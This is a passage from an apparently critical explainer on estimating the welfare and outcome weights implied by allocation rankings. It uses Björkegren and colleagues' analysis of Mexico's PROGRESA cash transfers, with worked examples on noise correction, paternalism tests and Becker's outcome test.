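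Predicted benefit was not much better as a guide, and clearly beat risk only for the small classes. In most of the other trials, Sharma and Wilder think there was too little data, or the recorded traits were too uninformative, to predict who would gain. When they simulated a much better prediction by letting the ranking use information from people's actual outcomes, targeting by benefit beat targeting by risk in all five trials. This simulation probably overstates how well the method can work, because some of the variation in outcomes is luck that no real prediction could foresee. The results on the real data matter for anyone auditing a policy, because they suggest that a trial large enough to show that a programme works may be far too small to show who benefits from it.

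### When there is no trial, or the trial left people out

Without a lottery, hidden differences between people who received the good and people who did not can bias the estimates. Sharma and Wilder simulated this bias by deleting trial data on the treated people with the largest estimated benefits and the untreated people with the smallest. When the original predictions were good, targeting by the biased estimates still did at least as well as risk-based targeting for a planner who weights everyone equally.

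They also asked how much extra weight high-risk people would need for risk-based targeting to do better. When they removed 10 per cent of the data, a person at the 75th percentile of risk had to count at least 26 times as much as a person at the 25th. When they removed 40 per cent, the results ranged from no extra weight for the Indian grants to about 18 times for acupuncture. For the small classes, none of the weights they tried was enough.

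These results are less reassuring for an audit than for targeting, because targeting needs only the right order of benefits, while welfare weights depend on their ratios. Suppose severe cases would truly gain three days and moderate cases six, and the clinic puts the severe cases first. With no base value, the weight on severe cases must be at least twice the weight on moderate cases. If an observational study overstates the severe cases' gain as five days, the order of benefits is still right, but the lower limit on their relative weight falls from 2 to 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2.

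A trial can also leave out people who appear in the ranking. PROGRESA's evaluation could measure effects only among eligible households, because ineligible households got nothing in any village. Björkegren and colleagues applied the same prediction equation to the ineligible households, who made up 14 per cent of the sample. This is reasonable if traits affect the benefit in the same way in both groups. They got qualitatively similar results when they ran step two on the eligible households alone, so the conclusions do not depend on the extrapolated predictions, though this does not test whether those predictions were right.

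### How noise in the predictions distorts the weights

Even unbiased predictions contain random error, but step two treats them as exact. Random error in a predictor usually makes its estimated coefficient too small, which statisticians call *attenuation*. Here, the outcome weights shrink and the welfare weights change to compensate. If a decision-maker puts severe cases first because they gain more, but noise in the trial data obscures those gains, the best-fitting weights will favour severe cases. The decision-maker can then appear to prefer that group for its own sake, even though the priority was based on benefit.

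*Simulation extrapolation*, or SIMEX, estimates how much error in the predictions distorts the weights. The analyst adds more random error to the predictions, estimates the weights again, and repeats this with larger and larger errors. The analyst then fits a curve to the estimates and extends it back to the point where the predictions would have no error.

Suppose the true coefficient in a simple regression is 0.5, the true benefits have a variance of 4, and the prediction errors have a variance of 1. The estimated coefficient is then 0.5 × 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.40. Adding enough noise to raise the error variance to 2 lowers the estimate to 0.33, and raising it to 3 lowers the estimate to 0.29. Extending the curve through these three points back to an error variance of zero gives 0.50, the true coefficient.

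The correction requires an estimate of the size of the original errors, which can come from the standard errors in step one, and an assumption about the shape of the curve. It does not correct for a prediction equation that omits an important trait. Björkegren and colleagues found that SIMEX barely changed their results. Where noise matters more, they suggest estimating both steps in a single model.

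A longer ranking does not average out the errors from step one. If the trial overstates the benefit for long-standing pain by two days, the prediction is two days too high for every such patient on the list. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, ranking more households improved precision substantially, provided the sample used to estimate benefits was large enough. Trials usually cost more than rankings, so it makes sense to simulate the whole procedure before deciding how large a trial to run.

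### Finding the weights that best explain the ranking

Step two uses the formula for V with the predicted benefits in place of the real ones. Björkegren and colleagues calculate the welfare weight by multiplying together one factor for each trait. If severe pain multiplies the weight by 1.5 and each dependent child multiplies it by 1.1, a patient in severe pain with two children has a weight of 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.8, relative to a childless patient in moderate pain. The factors must be positive, so an outcome cannot count as good for one person and bad for another.

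Björkegren and colleagues assume that the random errors in V follow an *extreme value distribution*, which is a lopsided bell curve. Under this assumption, if the decision-maker picks one person from a group, the probability of picking person *i* is exp(V(i)) divided by the sum of exp(V) for everyone in the group. exp(V) is about 2.718 raised to the power V.

The *exploded logit* treats a ranking as a series of such picks. The first place goes to someone from the whole group, the second to someone from those who remain, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the picks gives the probability of the whole ranking:

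P(ranking) = product over all *i* of [ exp(V(i)) ÷ sum of exp(V(k)) ]

In each fraction, *k* runs over person *i* and everyone ranked below *i*. (Björkegren and colleagues define the sum as covering only those ranked below *i*, but it has to include *i* for the fractions to be probabilities.) The series of picks is only a way to calculate the probability, and the decision-maker need not have filled the places one at a time.

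The analyst looks for the values that maximise this probability, known as the *maximum likelihood* estimates. A computer searches for them using the logarithm of the probability, which turns a long product into a sum. Because the welfare weights multiply the outcome weights, the search can settle on values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. Starting the search from several points helps to catch this.

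### The calculation for three patients

Suppose the clinic ranks Ines first, Marta second and Piet third. Ines has moderate pain and would gain eight pain-free days. Marta has severe pain and would gain six. Piet has moderate pain and would gain three. To keep the arithmetic short, we count only pain-free days and set both the base value and the welfare weight of moderate cases to 1. The unknowns are the value of a pain-free day, *b*, and the welfare weight of a severe case, *w*.

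We start with b = 0.25 and w = 1. V is then 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 for Ines, 2.5 for Marta and 1.75 for Piet, and exp(V) is 20.1, 12.2 and 5.8. The probability that Ines comes first is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 12.2 + 5.8) = 0.53. If she does, the probability that Marta comes second is 12.2 ÷ (12.2 + 5.8) = 0.68. Piet is then certain to come last, so the probability of the whole ranking is 0.53 × 0.68 = 0.36.

The table compares this with two other explanations.

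| Explanation | V for Ines, Marta, Piet | Probability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits count, equal weights (b = 0.25, w = 1) | 3, 2.5, 1.75 | 0.53 × 0.68 = 0.36 |
| Benefits count, severe cases weigh more (b = 0.25, w = 1.5) | 3, 3.75, 1.75 | 0.29 × 0.88 = 0.26 |
| Benefits do not count, severe cases weigh more (b = 0, w = 1.5) | 1, 1.5, 1 | 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.17 |

Three people can be ranked in six orders, so the probability of getting this ranking by chance is 0.17. The third explanation does no better than chance. The model predicts that Marta comes first and cannot explain why Ines ranks ahead of Piet, who has the same welfare weight.

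Three patients are too few to estimate *b*. Their ranking follows the order of benefits exactly, so with equal weights its probability rises to 0.83 as *b* goes from 0.25 to 1, and approaches 1 as *b* increases further. The best estimate is therefore infinite. In a longer ranking, some patients come before others who would gain more, for no visible reason, and these cases keep the estimate finite.

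### Fixing the units

If we double every V and the size of the random errors, every probability stays the same. The analyst therefore cannot estimate the absolute size of the weights from the data, and has to choose units by fixing two of three quantities: the size of the random errors, the base value, and the welfare weight of some reference person. Any two will do, but the analyst has to estimate the third, because it determines how closely the ranking follows the formula. In the calculation for Ines, Marta and Piet, we fixed all three to save work.

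Björkegren and colleagues set both the size of the errors and the base value to 1. An outcome weight of 0.25 on pain-free days then means that one such day is worth a quarter of the value of giving someone a place regardless of the results. If the true base value is close to zero, the outcome weights become very large on this scale. In the 2022 version, they instead set the outcome weight on consumption to 1 and estimated the base value and the size of the errors.

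The base value can also be negative, which would mean that the decision-maker regards receiving the good as a burden. Björkegren and colleagues found that its sign could switch when they repeated the estimation on reweighted data, which made the margins of error hard to interpret. They kept the base value positive because that fitted the ranking better.

### Margins of error for both steps

A margin of error calculated from step two alone would be too narrow, because it would ignore the uncertainty in the predicted benefits. Björkegren and colleagues use a *Bayesian bootstrap*, which repeats the whole procedure many times. Each time, the computer draws a random number for every household that determines how much the household counts. It uses the same numbers to estimate the benefits and then the welfare and outcome weights. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain each weight is.

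An ordinary bootstrap draws households at random with replacement, so some appear several times. This is a problem for causal forests, because copies of one household can end up both in the data used to choose the splits and in the data used to estimate the effects. The Bayesian bootstrap avoids this by including each household exactly once.

Björkegren and colleagues draw the random numbers from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter set to 4. These numbers vary about half as much as in the standard version, where every parameter is 1, so anyone copying the method has to double the spread of the results before using it as a margin of error. If the lottery was between villages rather than households, all households in a village should share one random number.

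### When the record shows only who got the good

Many records list only who got the good and who did not. The analyst can treat this as a ranking with two levels, with all the recipients tied above everyone else, but it contains much less information than a full ranking. A full ranking of ten applicants gives 45 pairwise comparisons. If we know only which four got places, we have 4 × 6 = 24 comparisons, each between a recipient and someone who missed out.

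The loss of precision can be much larger than this count suggests. In the 2022 version, Björkegren and colleagues had 6,642 households, but using only eligibility instead of the full ranking raised the standard error of one welfare weight from 4.2 to 61.1. The weight on child sickness remained almost as precise. In the later version, the yes-or-no data gave similar estimates for most of the weights. If a points formula decided who was eligible, the points are worth requesting because they restore the full ranking.

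### Outcomes that recipients choose

Björkegren and colleagues show that the meaning of an outcome weight depends on whether recipients have a choice in the outcome, as when a family decides how to spend a cash grant, or have none, as with the immune response to a vaccine.

Suppose two families get the same grant, and one spends most of it on school costs while the other spends most of it on food. If each family spends its money where it thinks the money does most good, the last peso it spends on school is worth as much to it as the last peso it spends on food. The value of a small grant to a family therefore depends on how much it adds to the family's budget, whichever outcome improves. Economists derive this from the *envelope theorem*. A government that shares the families' valuations therefore has no reason to prefer the family that spends on school.

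When recipients choose all the outcomes, the value of giving the good to person *i* becomes

V(i) = w(i) × [ (b₁ − h₁) × Δ₁(i) + (b₂ − h₂) × Δ₂(i) + … + m + a ]

Here b₁ is the value the decision-maker places on the first outcome, h₁ is the value the recipient places on it, and *m* is what the looser budget is worth to the recipient. Step two estimates the sum of *m* and *a* and the differences, such as b₁ − h₁. For outcomes that nobody chooses, *h* drops out and the outcome weight has its usual meaning.

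Suppose a grant loosens the budgets of two families, which is worth 10 to each. Because of the grant, the first family's children also attend school four more days a month, and the second family's children attend one more. Both families value a school day at 1. The base value is zero and the welfare weights are equal.

| Government's value of a school day | V for the first family | V for the second family |
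|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 | 10 + 2 × 1 = 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 | 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 |

In the middle row, the estimated weight on schooling would be zero, although the government values a school day as much as the parents do. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the government did not care about schooling. In the bottom row, the weight would be negative, although the government places some value on schooling.

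This gives a test of *paternalism*, which here means valuing people's choices differently from how those people value them. If the policy is not paternalistic, the weights on all chosen outcomes should be zero. Björkegren and colleagues use a Wald test to check whether the estimates, taken together, are further from zero than would be expected given their margins of error.

A weight can differ from zero for reasons other than paternalism. A government may value schooling because educated children later benefit their neighbours, even if it thinks parents judge their own interests well. The looser budget may also be worth more to some families than to others, although the main model of Björkegren and colleagues assumes it is worth the same to all. If the families who value it more also spend more on school, schooling can get a positive weight without any paternalism. The reasoning about the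 last peso is also only approximate for large grants, such as the Kenyan ones. Noise in the predicted benefits, by contrast, pulls the weights towards zero and can hide real paternalism.

### Unequal costs and amounts

The procedure described so far assumes that everyone costs the same to treat. If costs differ, a decision-maker with a fixed budget should consider value per unit of cost, so the analyst can replace V(i) with V(i) divided by the cost of treating person *i*. Without this adjustment, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the decision-maker gives a lower welfare weight to people who are expensive to reach. For example, a decision-maker may rank remote villages lower because the programme costs twice as much to deliver there.

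Dividing by cost works well when each person takes up a small part of the budget. Otherwise, the best allocation can leave out the person with the highest ratio of value to cost. Suppose the budget is 4. Treating one patient costs 3 and has a value of 12, or 4 per unit of cost. Treating either of two others costs 2 and has a value of 7, or 3.5 per unit. Treating the first patient leaves 1 unit unspent and gives a total value of 12. Treating the other two gives 14. Björkegren and colleagues note that using up a budget exactly turns the allocation into a combinatorial problem, in which the decision-maker compares whole groups of recipients. A simple ranking model may then give the wrong explanation for the choice.

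If people can receive different amounts of the good, the procedure compares small increases. The first step is to estimate how much each person would gain from slightly more of the good. The second is to look for the weights that make this extra amount equally valuable for everyone, given the amounts they actually received.

### Spillovers onto other people

Giving the good to one person can also help or harm others. If a vaccine is worth 1 to a nurse and 2 to a retired man, and the nurse gets it first, an analyst who counts only direct benefits will conclude that the nurse has at least twice the man's welfare weight. But if vaccinating the nurse also protects patients, a benefit worth 3 in total, and vaccinating the man protects nobody else, equal weights explain the choice, since the totals are 4 and 2. The analyst should add these effects to V, multiplying each by the welfare weight of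 the person affected.

If every recipient creates the same spillovers, they add the same amount to everyone's V and do not affect the ranking. Spillovers are harder to account for when some recipients create more than others. In Mexico, households that got PROGRESA grants shared some of the money with neighbours through gifts and loans, but Björkegren and colleagues could estimate only the average effect. They suggest an experiment that varies the mix of recipients, for example by treating indigenous households in some villages and non-indigenous households in others, and compares how the untreated neighbours fare.

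In the Kenyan trial, each dollar of grants raised local economic activity by an estimated $2.50, so spillovers were substantial. But Haushofer and colleagues could not readily estimate which recipients created the largest spillovers, and they write that doing so would take an experiment even larger than theirs.

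## A worked case: Mexico's PROGRESA cash transfers

The Mexican federal government launched PROGRESA in 1997 to alleviate poverty and improve the health and schooling of poor children. It paid households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, on condition that they saw a doctor regularly, kept their children in school, or both. About 99 per cent of enrolled households met these conditions, which Björkegren and colleagues ignore for simplicity.

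Officials first selected poor villages and then ranked the households in each by a poverty score. To build the score, they first classified each household as poor or not poor from its income per head. They then used *discriminant analysis*, which finds the combination of traits that best separates two groups, to approximate this classification from traits such as household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Finally, they took the list of eligible households to a meeting in each community, and a few households changed classification as a result.

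No one had to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare should count. If speaking an indigenous language helped to predict poverty, the technique would give it points for that reason alone. The weights that follow describe values that fit the ranking, but officials may never have held those values.

### The trial and the sample

Administrators staggered the rollout and used a lottery to decide which villages went first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and 186 waited until 2000. Before the payments began, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on a wide range of traits.

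Björkegren and colleagues estimated the weights from the ranking of 7,767 households, each with a child aged 5 or under and another aged 6 to 16. They estimated the benefits from 6,784 potentially eligible households. The results therefore concern priorities among families with children in poor villages, and may not hold for Mexico as a whole. Nearly all of these families qualified for almost the same transfer, so it is reasonable to assume they cost the same to treat.

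The three outcomes were the logarithm of monthly consumption per head, sick days per young child, and missed school days per older child. On average, the programme raised log consumption by 0.149, which means consumption rose by about 16 per cent. It reduced sick days by 0.165 per child over four weeks. It had almost no effect on missed school days, which fell by 0.005 per child with a standard error of 0.028.

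To predict how these effects differed between households, the researchers used many traits, including the number of members of each sex in various age bands. They let the welfare weights depend on only five traits: income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the household head. The exclusion restriction was that the detailed mix of ages and sexes, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affected benefits but not weights.

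### Raw priority and implied weights

Björkegren and colleagues first fitted the ranking model without the benefits, which shows which traits went with a higher rank, whatever the reason. They then added the predicted benefits and estimated the weights again. The table gives both sets of results as logarithms, so zero means no difference and a positive number means higher priority or a higher weight.

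| Trait | Raw priority | Implied weight (95% interval) | Effect on the implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | 0.606 | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 16% lower |
| Log of income | −0.237 | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | 12% lower if income doubles |
| Household size | 0.116 | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 11% higher per extra person |
| Age of head | −0.020 | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | 15% lower per ten years |
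| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | 52% lower |

For four of the five traits, accounting for how much households benefited changes their estimated priority only a little. Poorer, larger and less educated households ranked higher, and most of that priority remains after this adjustment. The weight on household size hardly changes.

For indigenous households, the sign changes. A model without benefits can explain their high places only by giving them 1.83 times the weight of other households (the number whose logarithm is 0.606). Once the benefits are in the model, the best-fitting weight is 0.84 times that of other households. (Björkegren and colleagues read the logarithm directly as a percentage and report a weight 17.4 per cent lower.)

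The change comes from consumption. In the 2022 version of the work, a regression estimated that the programme raised log consumption by 0.146 more in indigenous households than in others, while the differences in health and schooling were small and uncertain. A rough calculation shows what this does to the weights. Take two households that are alike except that one is indigenous, and suppose log consumption rises by 0.09 in the non-indigenous household and by 0.236 in the indigenous one. The estimated outcome weight on log consumption is 6.07 and the base value is 1. If we leave out health and schooling, the sums in brackets in the formula for V are

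non-indigenous: 1 + 6.07 × 0.09 = 1.55

indigenous: 1 + 6.07 × 0.236 = 2.43

With equal welfare weights, V would be 57 per cent higher for the indigenous household. The household's weight of 0.84 reduces that lead to 32 per cent, but it still comes first.

Björkegren and colleagues ran this comparison on the whole sample by keeping the estimated outcome weights, setting all the welfare weights equal, and ranking the households again. The raw priority of indigenous households was 1.987 in the new ranking, compared with 0.606 in the real one. Valuing everyone's gains equally would have put indigenous households much further ahead than PROGRESA did, and the model accounts for the difference with a lower welfare weight for them.

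Scale may explain part of the gap between 1.987 and 0.606, but only a little. If the simulated ranking follows the formula exactly, it contains none of the random error in the real one, and less error tends to produce larger coefficients. Dividing by the coefficient on income roughly removes this difference. The priority for indigenous households is then about 2.6 times as large as the priority for low income in the real ranking, and about 10.9 times as large under equal weights.

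### What the ranking implies about outcomes

| Outcome | Outcome weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Log of consumption per head | 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19) |
| Missed school day | −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) |
| Child sick day | −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56) |
| Base value | 1 (fixed) |

The interval for missed school days barely excludes zero, and the estimate for sick days is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that, on average, 55 per cent of the value of treating a household comes from the base value and about 45 per cent from consumption. Health and schooling together contribute less than 1 per cent, although the programme's documents emphasised both.

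Families decide how to spend a grant, so these weights measure how much the policy's valuation of an outcome differs from the family's. They therefore do not show indifference to children. The base value includes the value to the family of having more money to spend. It equals the value of a 0.16 rise in log consumption (1 ÷ 6.07), or 23.1 pesos per person per month. The average transfer was 33.9 pesos per person.

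On this reading, the large weight on consumption is a sign of paternalism. VoxDev suggests the designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and so directed the money to households that would spend it rather than save it.

A less interesting possibility is that the priority the model attributes to consumption gains was really for poverty. The score was designed to find poor households, and a fixed sum raises log consumption more in a household that consumes little. If reported income misses some of a household's poverty, households that are poorer than they look will tend both to rank higher and to gain more in log consumption. Björkegren and colleagues themselves describe this problem of unmeasured neediness, and PROGRESA seems quite exposed to it.

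Formal tests within the model reject the hypotheses that all welfare weights are equal (p of about 4 × 10⁻³¹) and that there is no paternalism (p of about 4 × 10⁻¹³). These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still reflect a wrong exclusion restriction or a missing measure of poverty.

The split between consumption and the base value also changed between versions of the paper. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021) attributed 98 per cent of the median household's value to the base value in a first draft of *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*. In the 2022 version, consumption contributed more than the base value did. The finding that the ranking puts a high value on consumption is therefore recent, and less settled than a reader would conclude from the p-values.

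### How firm the result on indigenous households is

The result depends on counting consumption as an outcome. When Björkegren and colleagues left it out and used only health or schooling, the estimates were close to the raw priorities, with indigenous households given much higher priority. This makes sense, because consumption was the outcome on which indigenous households gained more.

The weight on indigenous households also depends on the scale used for consumption. With consumption in pesos rather than logarithms, the weight turned positive, although it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. If indigenous families consume less to begin with, the same gain in pesos counts for more on a logarithmic scale, so explaining their places in the ranking takes a higher welfare weight when consumption is in pesos.

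The logarithmic scale is better for most purposes, and Björkegren and colleagues cite research on self-reported wellbeing in Mexico that is compatible with it. The positive weight from the peso version is poor evidence of ethnic favouritism, because it may only reflect that money is worth more to poorer people.

The sign changed again, to positive, when the researchers used only the record of who was eligible and ignored the order within each group. The interval only just excluded zero, and the estimate was again smaller, relative to the other coefficients, than the raw priority would suggest. An auditor with only a list of recipients could therefore have reported that PROGRESA slightly favoured indigenous households, the opposite of what an auditor would have reported from the full scores.

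The size of the consumption weight also matters. In another check, the researchers set this weight equal to the base value, making it 1 instead of the estimated 6.07. In the rough calculation for two households, the sums in brackets would then be 1.09 and 1.24. The indigenous household's advantage from its benefit falls from 57 per cent to 13 per cent, so the welfare weight has to account for more of its priority. The welfare weight on indigenous households turned positive in this check and in the similar ones for health and schooling, though in most cases it was smaller than the raw priority.

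So the negative sign requires a large consumption weight, whose estimate depends on the exclusion restriction. The choice of excluded traits is open to dispute because household structure was part of the poverty score. Officials may have had no view on whether a household with three toddlers deserved more weight than one with three teenagers, but the score could still rank them differently if one kind of household was more likely to be poor. In the model, this difference can affect the ranking only through the predicted benefits, so it could push the estimated consumption weight up or down for reasons unrelated to how much anyone valued consumption.

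The 2021 draft gives another reason for doubt. It let the weights depend on the numbers of adults, young children and older children, and found higher weights for households with more children and lower weights for those with more adults. The later versions leave that kind of detail out of the weights. Björkegren and colleagues justify this by saying that every household in the newer sample has both young and older children, so the remaining differences in age and sex are less likely to matter to a policymaker. That is plausible, but a government could easily care whether a family has one small child or four. It is some reassurance that almost all the results were qualitatively unchanged when they tried different sets of traits in the weights.

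Several other checks supported the main result. Replacing the regression with a causal forest gave similar estimates, as did correcting for noisy predictions. The trial could not measure benefits for ineligible households, so these were extrapolated, but dropping those households from the ranking also left the results qualitatively similar.

The margin of error may be too narrow, however. The researchers describe drawing a separate random number for each household in the bootstrap, but the lottery assigned whole villages. Families in the same village share a harvest and a local labour market, so 6,784 households provide less information about the programme's effects than 6,784 separately randomised ones would. The upper end of the interval for indigenous households is −0.042, so a wider interval might include zero.

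The claim in the paper's abstract has changed considerably between versions. In 2021, Björkegren and colleagues reported that the allocation implied higher weights on indigenous households, but the estimate was 0.116 with a standard error of 0.099, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had measured consumption in pesos, added the contributions of the traits to the weight instead of multiplying them, and used 13,438 households, many without young children. In that draft, the causal forest did not use indigenous status to predict consumption gains. In the 2022 version, which used logarithms and only families with children of both ages, indigenous status was the most important predictor.

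The 2022 abstract states that indigenous households "were in fact assigned a lower welfare weight", and the body of the paper puts the weight 11.7 per cent below that of other households. The final abstract makes only the weaker claim that the programme "did not actually assign them a higher welfare weight", although the new estimate is further below zero than the old one. VoxDev similarly reports no implicit favouritism towards indigenous households and only "some evidence" that they were slightly disfavoured.

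Weakening the claim was wise, but even the final wording fails in the versions with pesos or with eligibility alone, where the weight is positive. A safer claim is that indigenous families gained more consumption from the programme, and that this accounts for much of their priority if consumption counts. Whether their remaining weight is slightly above or below that of other households depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently.

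### The 2003 score and the views of residents

The government expanded the programme in 2003 and changed the poverty score to give older and smaller households higher priority. Björkegren and colleagues applied the new score to the same 7,767 households and kept the same estimates of benefit, so any change in the implied weights comes from the new score.

In 2023 they also surveyed 429 Mexican residents about how a cash programme should set its priorities. They used *price lists*, which find the point at which a person switches from one option to another. For example, a list from an earlier round of the survey, in 2021, describes two households that differ in one trait. Respondents choose between giving 600 pesos per person to household A and giving household B an amount that rises from 75 to 2,700 pesos down the list. A respondent who is indifferent when B would get 450 pesos gives B's gains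 600 ÷ 450 = 1.33 times the weight of A's.

To obtain outcome weights, the researchers asked survey respondents how a household would choose between an outcome and a sum of money, and then how much society should value the outcome compared with how much the household's decision-maker values it. The next table compares the median answers with the weights from the two scores. The survey's outcome weights have no natural scale, so the researchers rescaled them to match the average size of the 1999 estimates, and only their relative sizes are informative.

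| | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Log of income | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Household size | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Age of head | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |
| Log of consumption | 6.07 | 2.23 | 4.67 |
| Missed school day | −0.48 | −0.32 | −1.19 |
| Child sick day | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.74 |

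The 2003 score implies a slightly higher weight on indigenous households, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.196. It also implies much less extra weight on the poor. A household with twice the income of another had a weight 12 per cent lower under the 1999 score and 5 per cent lower under the 2003 score. The lower weight on older household heads almost disappeared.

These changes need not mean that the government's values had changed. Björkegren and colleagues note that a policymaker who expects people to misreport a trait may give it fewer points than it would otherwise get. They think this effect was negligible for the first score, which came from a pilot. But by 2003, families had had several years to learn what the programme rewarded. Income is easier to hide than the number of people in a house, so a designer who cared about the poor as much as before might still have relied less on income.

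Björkegren and colleagues describe the values implied by the 1999 score as similar to those of residents. The two agree in direction on poverty, household size and education, but the magnitudes often differ. Residents would give a household with an educated head about 6 per cent less weight, whereas the 1999 score implies 52 per cent less. On indigenous status and age, even the direction differs. VoxDev identifies indigenous status as a mismatch that a value audit could help to correct.

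The 2003 weights on indigenous status and income are almost identical to the residents' answers. The match is weak for income, because the survey's interval runs from −0.270 to 0.129 and includes both scores' estimates. The survey results also vary between rounds. In the 2021 round, which had 315 respondents, the estimated weight on indigenous households was negative, but the margin of error was so wide that the true weight could easily be positive.

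Relative to consumption, residents put about three times as much weight on a missed school day as the 1999 score implies, and far more weight on a sick day than it implies. They valued children's health more than they expected parents to. In separate questions about whether the government should trust parents or support children directly, they also leaned towards paternalism. The 1999 score and residents' weights both depart from families' own choices, but residents' weights depart much further in favour of health and schooling.

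### Choosing a rule from stated values

A designer can run the calculation in reverse by stating the values first and ranking households by the resulting V. The designer can then fit the simple ranking model to that ranking to see which traits the new rule favours, and add up the recipients' predicted benefits to see what the rule should achieve.

Björkegren and colleagues did this for five sets of values, each time giving the grant to as many households as PROGRESA did. For the rules based on a single outcome, they kept the welfare weights from the 1999 score and set the base value to zero. The table shows consumption relative to the actual programme, and its last two columns give average days per child.

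| Values behind the rule | Priority for indigenous head | Priority for log of income | Consumption | Missed school days | Sick days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 score | 0.606 | −0.237 | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' values | 2.289 | −0.344 | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption | 2.372 | −0.375 | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
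| Only schooling | −0.114 | 0.303 | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health | −0.023 | 0.178 | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

A policymaker who cared only about schooling would put richer households first, even while keeping the extra welfare weight on the poor, because the programme was predicted to reduce missed school days more among richer families. That rule could look like favouritism towards the better-off, even though the policymaker doesn't value them more. A policymaker who cared only about consumption would put indigenous and poorer households first. Residents' values would give indigenous households much higher priority than the actual score did, although residents put only about 7 per cent more weight on them. Most of that priority comes from the consumption gain.

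The averages differ little between rules, partly because about 86 per cent of the households in the sample were eligible. A new rule mainly changes which 14 per cent miss out. The choice of values could matter much more in a programme with places for only a tenth of the applicants.

The predicted improvements are also likely to be too large. The researchers used the same predictions to choose the recipients and to calculate the results, which makes the results prone to the winner's curse. This is especially worrying for the schooling rule, which is predicted to cut missed school days by 14 per cent even though the programme's average effect on them was close to zero. A fairer test would choose the recipients using predictions from half of the villages and measure the results in the other half.

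Some of the rules also change with the method. The rule for schooling put richer households first in the 2021 and 2022 versions as well as the final one, which makes that result more believable. The rule for health gave indigenous households a clear advantage in the 2022 version but almost none in the final one. A health ministry that had adopted the earlier rule would have given these households a priority that the final version largely removed.

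Björkegren and colleagues also map the *frontier*, the set of average outcomes where no allocation could improve one outcome without worsening another. The rules that value a single outcome lie at its corners. The actual programme lies just inside it, within about 1 per cent of consumption, 0.001 sick days and 0.005 missed school days. These averages weight every household equally, so a rule can fall short of the frontier without being wasteful. A government that gives extra weight to the poor may accept a slightly worse average in return for larger gains among poor families.

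On this map, the actual programme is close to the rule that follows residents' values. The two differ by 1.4 per cent of consumption and about a hundredth of a day of sickness per child. But the map shows only averages, and the two rules treat indigenous families very differently. To know whether a new rule matches the public's values, a designer needs to compare who would receive the grant under each rule as well as the grants' average effects.

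## Testing yes-or-no decisions by the benefit to the last person admitted

A single choice between two patients sets only a lower or an upper limit on the ratio of their weights. The limits meet at the margin of admission, where the decision-maker is almost indifferent between admitting a patient and refusing one. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which checks for favouritism at this margin.

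One of Becker's examples was mortgage lending. If a bank's loans to Black borrowers earn more than its loans to white borrowers, the bank has probably held Black applicants to a stricter standard and given up profit by doing so. Comparing approval rates, often called a *benchmark test*, proves little, because applicants from one group may be less likely to repay. In *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) trace the outcome test to Becker's idea that biased people will give up some benefit to favour one group.

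### The test restated for allocation

Suppose the clinic can now open as many places on its course as it likes, at a cost of *c* each. It admits patients from each group, starting with those who would gain most, until a further place is no longer worth its cost. If m(A) is the benefit to the marginal recipient in group A, and there is no base value, then

w(A) × m(A) = c = w(B) × m(B), and therefore w(A) ÷ w(B) = m(B) ÷ m(A)

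If the last severe case admitted gains 4 days and the last moderate case gains 6, a severe case has 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times the weight of a moderate one. The favoured group is the one whose marginal recipient gains less, because the clinic has gone further down the list for its sake. (Here "favoured" means only that the group has a higher weight, which could still be general priority.)

A base value changes the ratio of the weights but not which weight is larger. If handing out a place is worth 4 days in itself, the ratio is (6 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 1.25. When the marginal benefits are equal, the weights are equal for any base value, so an analyst can test for equal weights without knowing the base value.

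### Why averages mislead

Records usually show who got the good, but seldom who only just got it. The average benefit of all recipients is easier to compare, but it can differ from the benefit to the last person admitted.

Suppose the clinic applies the same threshold to two groups, admitting anyone who would gain at least 5 days. Recipients' gains are spread evenly from 5 to 6 days in the first group, averaging 5.5, and from 5 to 15 days in the second, averaging 10. An analyst who used the averages would report that the clinic gives the first group 10 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.8 times the weight of the second, although it favours neither. Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality*, because the difference in averages comes from people well above the threshold.

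Two groups can also have the same average gain when the clinic favours one of them. If gains in the second group ran evenly from 1 to 10 days, both averages would be 5.5 days. The bars would be 5 days for the first group and 1 day for the second, so the clinic would be giving the second group five times the weight of the first.

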